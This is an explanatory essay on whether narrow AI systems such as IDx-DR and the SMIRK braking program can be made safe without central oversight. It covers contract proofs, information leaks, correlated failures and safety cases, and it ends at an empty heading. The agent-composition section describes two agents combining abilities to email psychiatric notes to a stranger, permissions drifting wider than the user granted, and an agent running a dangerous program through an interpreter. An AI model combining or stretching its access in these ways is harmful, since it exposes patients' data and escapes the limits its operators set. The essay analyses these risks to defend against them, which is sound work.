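# Whether specialised AI systems can be safe and ethical without a central governing framework

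## What the question asks and which answers are given

Many AI systems do one job in one field, such as reading mammograms, driving taxis around a mapped city, setting prices or ranking job applicants. People who build, buy and regulate these systems disagree about how to make them safe and ethical. Some think the maker, the user and the field's regulator can do it one system at a time. Others think a central framework must also govern the systems together.

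IDx-DR is an extremely narrow AI system that checks for diabetic eye disease. An operator in a doctor's surgery photographs each of the patient's retinas twice, and software on a remote server reports whether it has found more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also reading the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

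IDx, the maker, had the most to check. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision, lists an analysis of hazards, tests of the software and minimum specifications for the photographs. IDx also ran a trial with 900 adults at ten primary-care sites, where the operators had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. Expert graders found the disease in 198 of the participants whose results the company could fully analyse. The program caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. This was above the threshold of 85%, though the lower end of the confidence interval was 81.9%. IDx also wrote a protocol that specifies how large a software change must be before the company has to go back to the FDA.

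Clinic staff must make the checks that can't be done at the factory. They must make sure that the patient is an adult with diabetes who hasn't already been diagnosed with retinopathy, that the camera is a Topcon NW400 (the only one the decision allows), and that someone acts on the result. If the program gives no result, the patient needs another test or an eye specialist, because the failure may itself be a sign of disease.

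The FDA decides what counts as enough evidence. Its rule for retinal software, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires accuracy figures with confidence intervals, data on how results vary with the operator and the camera, and a test of whether the training works. The label must warn against screening for any disease beyond the approved ones. None of these requirements concerns other companies' software. If a second program books the referrals and a third decides which of them an insurer pays for, the rule does not cover how the three behave together. Much of the disagreement is about whether that gap is harmless.

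### Three ways to bound a system

A domain-bounded system is meant for one kind of task in one setting. Its maker may have built it only for that use, its operator may permit only that use, or a regulator may have approved only that use. These limits fail in different ways.

A system bounded by capability can do only the task it was built for. IDx-DR analyses retinal photographs and returns a finding about one disease, and no user input can make it write a prescription. This limit lasts as long as the software stays the same.

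A system limited by its interface and permissions has abilities that its operators prevent it from using. For example, a hospital might use a general language model to manage its appointment book and give it access to nothing else. The model keeps its other abilities, so the limit is only as reliable as the controls that enforce it. Those controls matter a great deal if, as the engineer Eric Drexler has argued, even very capable AI can take the form of many bounded services.

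A system limited by label is approved only for what the label specifies. For example, the FDA (2026) renamed a class of software for examining skin lesions to specify that it is for use "by physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer". This restricts who may use the software, but the software would presumably still return an answer to an untrained user.

Most real systems mix the three. In IDx-DR, capability limits the outputs and a quality check limits which photographs are accepted, but only the label limits which patients are photographed. The program receives images but no medical history, so it has no obvious way to detect that a patient does not have diabetes. The trial supports its use on the patients named in the label, and the clinic's staff keep other patients from being tested.

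### Two meanings of "central framework"

A central framework can mean a law or regulator that covers AI in every field. Lawyers call this horizontal regulation. Under sectoral regulation, the regulator of a field such as medicine or aviation makes rules for that field alone. The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, and IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* contrasts it with Britain's reliance on sector regulators. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the White House framework of March 2026 as a series of proposals to Congress. The framework would create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

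"Central governing framework" can also mean an overseer who watches the combined effects of many systems on the same patients, market or road, and who has the power to step in.

Legal duties common to all AI systems and supervision of how those systems interact can each exist without the other. A legislature could impose identical duties on every AI system in the country and have inspectors examine each one separately, with nobody looking at the combined effect. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, supervise the joint behaviour of aircraft from many makers and airlines but have no authority outside aviation. An argument for one arrangement is therefore not, by itself, an argument for the other.

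### Assurance, emergent risk and "ethical"

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and its research contractors, defines assurance as grounds for enough confidence that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". This definition depends heavily on the defined scope, or operating domain, which is the stated places, inputs, users, weather or patients for which the system is meant to work (engineers say "operational design domain"). Local assurance is justified confidence that one system is safe in its stated setting, based on examining that system and setting alone.

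Engineers often set out the grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Kapusta and colleagues call the general form an assurance case, and the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a demanding version. Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how probable it is. No system reduces risk to zero, so engineers argue that the system is "safe enough", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable.

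Even a single system can have a fault that its separate examiners all miss. In a hypothetical example from Kapusta and colleagues, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, while a security team looks for the usual weaknesses in its software. Neither checks whether a doctored input to the robot's sensors could make it move dangerously. The example shows that separate approvals for one machine may not add up to local assurance. It does not refute the idea of local assurance, since one team examining the whole robot could find the fault.

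Composition is the joining of systems, either because one passes its output to another or because both act on the same people, market or environment. An emergent risk is a risk that arises from such interaction and does not appear when each system is examined alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, defines emergence more strictly, as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. The looser definition fits the question better because it includes risks that someone could predict by examining the systems together. For example, an economist with access to two pricing programs might well predict that they would drive each other's prices up, but each seller's auditor has access to only one.

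"Ethical" could take in a great deal, so it needs a meaning that an outsider can check. Three requirements will serve:

- The system treats people fairly. For IDx-DR this includes whether it catches the disease as often in one ethnic group as in another. In the trial 63.4% of participants were white, 28.6% African American and 1.6% Asian. The Asian share comes to about 14 people, too few to settle the matter for them.
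- It respects consent. Patients should know that software reads their photographs, and be able to refuse.
- Someone is answerable for harm, for instance to one of the 25 people in the trial whose disease the program missed.

Fairness, accountability and redress are also among the principles that the British government wants regulators to apply to AI, according to the law firm Moore Barlow's *AI Regulation in the UK* (2025), which does not list consent separately. The three requirements do not cover whether software should be doing a task at all, such as ranking job applicants, and auditing a given system will not settle that question.

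### Three answers

The British government comes closest to holding that local assurance is enough. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, defended this position in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because AI is a general-purpose technology and sector regulators already understand the risks, consumers and competition in their fields. Her colleague Kanishka Narayan had said the same of the "vast majority" of systems in a written answer that February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In January the government had written to 19 regulators for their plans. The template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asks them to explain how existing rules apply to AI and to make their approval procedures work for products that change after approval.

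Ministers hold a qualified version of this answer. Baroness Lloyd pointed out that data protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to AI, and that in some areas they apply across sectors. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September a government spokesperson was saying "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". That reservation is about the most advanced AI, though, and hardly applies to a program that reads retinal images.

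Others answer that separate sectors need common minimum rules. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued in the same June debate for a short law that would oblige existing regulators to adopt shared principles, but he does not want a single AI regulator. An opinion article, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, goes further and calls cross-sector, cross-economy legislation urgent. It cites a warning from Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that a wait-and-see approach turns into tackling problems one by one as they keep appearing. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill because of the scale of the threats it sees to human rights.

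Both sides start from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology. In a speech reprinted in Westminster Brief, a peer argued that cross-sectoral regulation will come because all general-purpose technologies require regulation, and named electricity, rail and nuclear power. These examples do not clearly support the argument, since each has its own regulator in Britain. The minister drew the opposite conclusion. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the harms that matter are similar across fields. Common rules would then save each regulator from discovering the harms separately, but if the harms differ, such rules will be either vague or wrong for some fields.

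The remaining answer is that joint behaviour needs its own oversight. Darius and colleagues argue that well-behaved components do not always produce a well-behaved whole, so people must also assess the system as a whole. Their scenarios include trading agents on an electricity grid that herd or come to collude without any agreement, and social welfare agents whose interaction amounts to an unplanned scoring of citizens. The textbook site AI Safety Book makes the general claim that complex systems cannot be understood by examining their components in isolation. These are reasons to expect trouble, but the Fraunhofer scenarios are constructed from existing research, and Darius and colleagues describe the study of such risks as only beginning. The need to assess the whole system also leaves open who should do it. A grid operator or a financial regulator might already be well placed, in which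 case the oversight would be sectoral.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The three answers make different factual claims, and no one kind of evidence bears on all of them.

- Mathematical proofs can establish when safe components make a safe whole. They often work with contracts, which pair what a component assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees when the assumption holds. A proof covers every case that meets its premises. It cannot establish that a particular hospital or road meets them.
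- Safety cases expose the reasoning about one system to criticism. Whatever their authors left out of the operating domain goes unexamined, and that may include other companies' systems.
- In laboratory experiments researchers can put several systems together and change one thing at a time, which makes experiments good at showing that a joint effect is possible. The researchers also chose the market or the game, so the frequency of the effect outside the laboratory stays open.
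- Clinical trials measure a device on real patients. A trial like IDx's, with one program at ten sites, cannot show what happens once every clinic in a region relies on the same program.
- Fleet records count the crashes of driverless cars over long distances in real traffic. Most of the other drivers in that traffic are still human, so the records say little about roads full of driverless cars from rival makers.
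- Fairness audits can find that one system treats two groups differently. An audit of one employer's software will not reveal an applicant whom every employer turns down because they all bought from the same supplier. That is a correlated failure: several systems fail on the same cases because they share a model, data, a supplier or a design.
- Market studies do observe many systems acting on one another, at real prices. Their difficulty is cause, because costs and demand were changing too.
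- Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how parts that each worked as designed produced a disaster between them. Investigators start from the disaster, so their reports cannot say how often similar parts combine without harm.
- Comparisons of legal regimes show who has the power to inspect, forbid or compensate. Countries differ in much besides their AI rules and the horizontal laws are young, so a comparison can seldom say which regime leaves people safer.

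## What proofs say about joining safe components

Whether safe components make a safe system depends a good deal on what "safe" means. If it means that a particular bad event never happens, engineers can often use short statements about the components to prove that the event never happens in the whole system. For other requirements, such as confidentiality, the same reasoning can fail even when every component works correctly.

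### How contracts work

The short statements are contracts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a simple example for an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text. The contract's assumption is that a policy service gives the agent valid authorisations, and its guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends a false authorisation, the agent can pay out the money without breaking the contract.

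To prove something about a system with many parts, an engineer works in this order:

1. Show, for each component, that it keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. The component's maker can do this alone.
2. Match every assumption to guarantees from other components that imply it, or to some known fact about the setting.
3. Show that the guarantees together imply the safety requirement for the whole.

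Steps 2 and 3 use only the contracts, so nobody has to re-examine the parts. A maker can replace a part with a new version without invalidating the proof, as long as the new version assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. This helps local assurance, because ten makers can each examine their own product and someone can then compare the ten short contracts.

An invented hospital example shows why the comparison matters. A glucose monitor guarantees that its readings are at most ten minutes old. An insulin-dosing program guarantees a safe dose if its readings are at most five minutes old. Each product passes its maker's tests, because the monitor's readings all arrive within ten minutes and the dosing program is tested only on fresh readings. Then a patient's blood sugar falls quickly, and the program gives too much insulin because it is using an eight-minute-old reading, even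 though both products met their contracts.

Anyone with both contracts could have found the fault without involving a patient, because the monitor guarantees readings at most ten minutes old and the other component needs them to be at most five minutes old. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out the general rule for joining contracts, which makes this check automatic. The joint contract guarantees everything that the parts guarantee, and it assumes whatever the parts need and don't supply to each other. For the hospital's pair, the remaining assumption is that readings are at most five minutes old, which the hospital now has to ensure. If the monitor guaranteed readings at most four minutes old, no assumption would remain.

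Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation that takes the specifications of the whole system and the existing part and returns the specification of the missing part. The hospital might find it needs a gate to block any reading more than five minutes old. The dosing program would then never act on a stale reading. But it might also go for long stretches without readings, leaving the patient without insulin.

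### Safe and stuck

A system that does nothing can meet many safety requirements. Suppose two driverless cars are at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each must wait to enter until the other has signalled that it is giving way, and a car that has signalled must stay where it is until the bridge is clear. Each maker proves that its car obeys these rules as long as the other car has obeyed them so far.

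This reasoning is valid for collisions, even though it looks circular because each proof assumes the other's conclusion. If either car ever broke the rules, there would be a first moment when that happened. Both cars would have kept the rules until then, so both assumptions would have held, and the proofs would imply that both cars kept the rules at that moment too. This is a contradiction, so neither car ever breaks the rules. The same argument works for any requirement whose breach happens at a definite time.

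Now suppose that each car signals only after it has received a signal. Both wait for ever, so they are safe only in the narrow sense that they never collide. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the cars crossing, a liveness property. Each maker can prove that its car will cross if the other gives way, but together the two proofs don't prove that either car will cross. The argument that ruled out collisions doesn't apply here, because waiting for ever has no first bad moment. Both makers need to use the same tie-breaking rule, such as priority for the car coming from the north.

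### An aircraft with a neural network

Step 1 is much harder when the component is a neural network, because there is usually no precise statement of what the network guarantees. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found a way to postpone this problem. They studied an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how many metres the plane is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. An industrial partner required the plane to stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

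The researchers write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that component M meets requirement P in any system that satisfies assumption A. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, and M₂ the camera and the network. Their rule is that if M₁ meets P under assumption A (⟨A, M₁, P⟩), and M₂ meets A without any assumption (⟨true, M₂, A⟩), then the whole system meets P with no further assumption.

They left the network out and let its estimates be arbitrarily wrong. They worked backwards from the error states of M₁ to compute every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe, and used this set as the assumption A. When they divided the plane's sideways position into three bands, the model of M₁ had 99 states and A had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states and A had 301, and a laptop computed A in about 82 seconds.

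They proved the first half of the rule. They call a proof of the second half infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. Instead, they turned the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's estimates and aborts the run as soon as a forbidden sequence appears. With the monitor, the modelled plane never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

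Here too, the system gives up progress for safety. The researchers estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. In their published figures, when the plane was in the outer band on one side, the network placed it in the centre band 68% of the time. For both networks they tested, the probability of an abort tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network. The model includes no other aircraft and stops at the abort, so the proof does not cover what the plane does next.

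This still seems like an achievement. The proof holds for any network and any weather, which no amount of simulation could establish. The part that must work correctly is now a simple monitor, though TaxiNet itself remains unproved.

### Why secrets leak between secure parts

Contracts of this kind describe what a system may do in a single run. That is enough for "the plane stays on the taxiway", since a record of one run shows whether it did. Confidentiality requires comparing runs, because whether a published figure depends on a secret is determined by what the system would have published if the secret had been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) showed that secure information flow is not a property of single runs, and introduced a wider class, hyperproperties, for requirements on a whole set of possible runs. Equal treatment of two groups of people also requires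 comparing runs.

Connecting two programs can leak information that neither leaks alone. Suppose two hospital programs handle confidential messages, and each publishes every evening whether it handled an odd or even number of them. Doctors send confidential requests to one of the programs. Both programs also send a random number of their own messages, equally likely to be odd or even, so neither published result alone gives an outsider any information about the doctors' requests. If the programs are connected so that each sends its random messages to the other, every such message appears in both counts. The two results then differ only if the doctors sent an odd number of requests, so an outsider who sees one "odd" and one "even" knows that at least one request came in.

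The failure occurs because the connection runs both ways. If only one program sent messages to the other, the receiver's own random messages would still blur its count. Non-interference is the requirement that secret activity should not affect what outsiders see. Daryl McCullough took up the problem of preserving it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), and later conjectured that it survives joining when there is no feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee proved this in *The composability of non-interference* (1995) and gave a method of joining that preserves non-interference when there is feedback.

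*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a security property called restrictiveness. If each system in a collection has this property, the connected whole has it too. Separately made systems can therefore be combined securely, but their makers have to choose the same property. A maker that tests its product alone has no obvious reason to prefer one that helps only when systems are connected.

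### Privacy has a running total

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. A release has privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

Suppose ten programs each publish one such release about the same patients, with independent random noise. The probability of a particular set of ten results is the product of the ten probabilities, so the factor for the whole set is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the joint ε is at most 10. Someone who began with even odds that a certain patient was in the data could reach odds of about 2.7 to 1 after one release and, in the worst case, about 22,000 to 1 after ten.

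Here the property does carry over, weakened by a known amount, but someone has to track the total ε. A rule that caps every product at ε = 1 would still let the total rise with each new product. Ten releases about quite different facts might together reveal much less than the worst case, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case even if it may never occur.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

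Suppose two programs each check scans for disease, and each misses 1% of diseased scans. If their misses are independent, both programs miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of diseased scans. If each program has miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or about 0.5%. Among a million diseased scans, both programs would miss about 5,000 instead of 100.

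Testing each program separately can't show which of these figures is right. If each program misses 1% of cases, the rate at which both miss the same case could be anywhere from zero to 1%, so separate tests can only justify a guarantee of 1%, the same as for one program alone.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides some evidence of how large the correlation can be. The researchers ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. If two checks each missed 1% of cases, that correlation would mean both missed about 0.92%, so the second check would catch fewer than a tenth of the first's misses. The researchers warn that this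 measure of correlation depends on how often each agent fails, so the figure may not transfer to medical scans or other settings.

Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the correlation. Getting that different model from another vendor had no further detectable effect. A hospital that buys its two checks from two companies may therefore gain little if both companies built on the same model.

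Correlated failures can help in a chain where every stage has to work, because when failures fall on the same cases, fewer cases fail in total. If two stages each fail 1% of the time, both work in 98.01% of cases when their failures are independent and in about 98.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation is a danger when people count a second check as an independent backup.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated what can be guaranteed without assuming that the stages fail independently. If four stages each work 75% of the time, the guaranteed reliability of the chain is zero, because each stage could fail on a different quarter of the cases. Measuring the stages running together raises this guarantee. On one set of four-stage data, their method certified a reliability of at least 25%, which rose to 41% when it used more of the joint measurements. Even these low guarantees require someone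 who can run all the stages on the same cases.

### Joining AI agents

Recent proofs about AI agents seem at first to contradict one another. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that combining two agents' policies can never add tools, widen access to memory or remove a requirement for human approval.

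Spera's proof needs only two abilities and one outcome that requires both. For example, one hospital agent can read psychiatric notes but can't send anything outside, and another can send email but can't read the notes. If the two agents are connected, they can email the notes to a stranger. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

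Spera's result covers agents that pool their abilities, so the pair can do whatever either could do and sometimes more. The policy theorem instead covers the case where both policies apply to the same action, so only what both allow is permitted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) narrows permissions in the same way when one agent delegates a task to another. The permitted resources, actions and data can only shrink, and the list of banned pairs of actions can only grow. Within Spera's framework, too, any subset of a safe set of abilities is safe. So narrowing permissions along a chain preserves safety, but combining different agents' abilities to produce one result can introduce danger.

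Spera examined 900 recorded or benchmark tasks that used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more inputs at once. Such steps therefore seem common, but the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous, and Spera does not claim that any of them led to a safety incident.

Spera goes further and says that better component design cannot fix the failure, which seems too strong. If the email agent's contract assumed that its incoming text contained no patient notes, anyone comparing the contracts would see that the other agent doesn't guarantee this. The theorem shows that checking each agent's abilities is not enough when its assumptions about the other agents are unstated, though many people would check them that way.

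Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, also offers a test for groups. It starts from a list of the smallest dangerous combinations of abilities, and a group is safe if its pooled abilities contain none of them. This works only if somebody already knows what the abilities can produce in combination. Two of the supporting theorems are also wrong, though neither error undermines the central result. According to one, each added ability brings diminishing returns, but in Spera's own three-part example the second ability adds one item on its own and two items after the first, so the returns increase. According to the other, checking whether a given combination is a smallest dangerous one is computationally hard, but Spera's own fast algorithm can do it by removing one ability at a time.

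The permission proofs also have weak points. *Bounded Agents* proves its results for types of action, so they depend on how actions are classified. A ban on reading notes and then sending mail can't work if the software files both under "use hospital data". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a common failure called authority drift, in which the effective permission at the tool is broader than what the user initially granted. That breaks the premise that permissions only shrink. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists conditions sufficient to prevent this kind of loss in a chain of security controls. For example, authority may grow only through a separately authenticated grant, and the action carried out must be exactly the one approved, including its destination and parameters. A single company might enforce these conditions throughout its own software, but if several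 companies were involved, each would depend on the others' record-keeping.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) sets a stricter condition for teams of trained agents, allowing two contracts to combine only if they cover no event in common. The proof is then almost immediate, because each event has one responsible component. Rival pricing programs that compete for the same sale are far from meeting this condition.

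All of this assumes that someone can establish what a single agent will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no general method can. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general. A list of approved tools doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

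Limits on time, memory and the size of values make the problem solvable in principle, but a tester who can only run the agent may have to try every possible state of its memory. A memory of ten entries with ten possible values each has about ten billion states.

These are worst-case results about agents in general, so it may still be possible to prove a particular, simple agent safe. An agent with strict time limits and very little memory, for example, has few states to check. This favours narrow systems, and a contract for software that only reads retinal images is a much more realistic goal than one for an agent that can write and run its own code.

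### What someone has to know about the other systems

A proof about one component applies only if its assumptions are true where the system runs. Checking those assumptions takes several kinds of knowledge, which different people have.

When one organisation connects the components, it can gather most of what a safety proof requires. A hospital knows which programs exchange data and in which directions, so it can look for feedback loops and demand contracts from suppliers before it buys. The contracts must define terms the same way. If one maker measures the age of a reading from when the blood sample was taken and another from when the reading was sent, a limit of "five minutes" in both contracts doesn't show that the programs are compatible. The hospital also needs notice of updates to each program. IDx's protocol with the FDA covers changes to IDx's own software, so an update to a connected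 program could weaken that program's guarantee without triggering the protocol.

Joint failure rates are harder to get than individual ones. A hospital can estimate how often two diagnostic programs fail together by running both on the same past scans, if it has enough scans with known outcomes. Only the suppliers know for certain whether both programs use the same underlying model, and they may regard that as a trade secret. If ten institutions hold a patient's data, none of them can calculate the patient's total privacy loss from its own records.

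Systems that meet only in a market or on a road have no common owner to do any of this. A seller's pricing program may be harmless on the assumption that rivals set their prices in some other way, but the rivals have good reason to keep their programs secret. A body with the legal power to demand information from all of them could check such assumptions. This might be a competition authority for prices and a road regulator for driverless cars.

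## How engineers argue that one bounded system is safe

Few systems that contain machine learning have a proof like the one for TaxiNet's monitor, so engineers usually have to argue from tests, analysis and design, and they set out that argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where safety used to mean following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking through how its own plant might fail. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the company has to argue that it is safe for a stated use.

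*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a program that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the researchers warn against ever using it in a real car. But they followed the steps a manufacturer would follow and published the numbers, so outsiders can check the argument.

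### The steps and the standards

Engineers define the system's operating domain, find the hazards and set a tolerable rate for each. They turn those rates into requirements for the learned component and test whether it meets them. Then they add an independent check with a safe fallback and monitor the system in use. Four documents cover different parts of this work.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a car works as designed, perhaps because its camera can't make out a person at dusk. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. Under ISO 21448, engineers first test the dangerous situations they know about, then search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk to be small enough. The standard excludes deliberate attacks.

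AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the parts of a system built with machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers similar topics for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, has the widest scope because it requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and feedback from its use on the road.

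None of the four specifies how many deaths are acceptable. Under AMLAS, experts in the field or a regulator must set the risk target. Assuring a single system therefore already depends on a decision from outside the engineering team, though a sector's own regulator could make it.

### Stating the operating domain

SMIRK's domain is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

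The researchers chose such a small domain so that they could finish the safety case, which still needed 34 separate documents and data sets. On a real road, a car would leave the domain as soon as another vehicle appeared. A narrow domain makes the argument easier, but somebody then has to keep the system inside it.

Engineers can work out the limits from the hazards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traced its causes to measurable conditions, including light, fog, rain and speed. An algorithm then adjusted the limits using records of simulated runs.

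Some of the adjusted limits look wrong. One group of rules excludes speeds just above 44 km/h but allows speeds above 57 km/h if less than 1.84 cm of rain is falling per hour. Driving faster seems unlikely to bring a parking car back into its safe domain. The most likely explanation is that the simulations included few runs at those speeds. An engineer should probably review any limits learned this way before a car uses them.

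Combinations of conditions are especially hard for experts to specify in advance. Suppose a car has driven safely in fog at low speed and in clear weather at high speed. If its engineers set one range for visibility and another for speed, they also approve high speed in fog, which nobody has tested.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions instead:

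1. Engineers sort the records into conditions that belong inside the domain and conditions that don't.
2. Each record inside the domain gives any new condition a score between 0 and 1. An identical condition scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the condition becomes less similar.
3. The scores αᵢ combine into one number, α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N). If two records each give 0.5 and the others give nothing, the result is 0.75.
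4. A condition counts as inside if α reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold with records they have held back, after deciding how often they will accept a wrong exclusion.
5. If a record known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the influence of the nearby records until it doesn't.

This method would give high speed in fog a low score because it resembles neither group of records. The researchers tried the method on artificial data and on a real case from aviation. Unlike a list someone draws up, the resulting domain follows the shape of the data, and two teams with the same records and settings will get the same domain.

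But conditions can resemble past ones and still be unsafe, and somebody still has to do the sorting in step 1. The method also covers only the conditions that somebody measured. If the records don't include how many other driverless cars were nearby, the domain will not limit their number.

### From hazards to requirements

At a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards. The program might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

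Engineers next decide how often each may happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is on course to hit a pedestrian once in 100,000 miles, that the driver brakes in time in 99 of 100 such cases, and that the program misses 7% of these pedestrians. If the program and the driver fail independently, the car hits a pedestrian about 0.7 times in 100 million miles. If drivers come to rely on the program and brake in time in only 90 of 100 cases, the figure rises to 7. The miss rate that engineers can tolerate therefore depends on how often the driver brakes in time, and Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to account for this over-reliance.

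The SMIRK team took its main target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an illustrative example in AMLAS instead of deriving it in this way, and then checked that it was workable. It also allowed the program to miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and to raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The targets are clear, but the safety case does not connect them to a number of injuries that anyone has accepted, which seems to me the weakest step in the argument.

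Engineers have to translate even good targets into requirements they can test a network against. For example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box the network draws around a person must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. Some errors are also more harmful than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70, but a simple accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally.

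The training data need requirements too. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem before training. In this way, a safety case can also serve fairness if somebody thinks to include the requirement.

### Testing SMIRK with a runtime check

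Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 new images. Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed pedestrians in only 0.18% of images. But its false alarm rate within 80 metres was 0.21%, about twice the limit.

The team had anticipated this and added a runtime check. A second network compresses the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian and tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this on the training images, so a poor copy suggests that the object is unlike anything in them. When the copy is poor, SMIRK ignores the object and leaves the driver in charge.

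With the check switched on, the false alarm rate fell to 0.015%, well within the limit. The miss rate within 50 metres rose to 3.2%, roughly 18 times what it had been, though still below 7%. The check reduced one hazard but increased the other, and whether that made the system safer overall depends on how reliably the driver brakes.

The published breakdown also shows that most of the misses added by the check involved one type of pedestrian, which an overall miss rate would not have shown. The test images contained three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Across all distances, the check added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker and 13 were of the woman. The training images had included two men and a woman in casual or business clothes but no construction workers, so the check may have treated his work clothes as a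 sign that he wasn't a pedestrian.

The team then tested the whole program in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as distance and speed. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including the four with the construction worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hardly slowed down before hitting them. SMIRK met its requirement to brake, but by then no requirement on the braking program could have prevented the collision.

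### How much testing is enough

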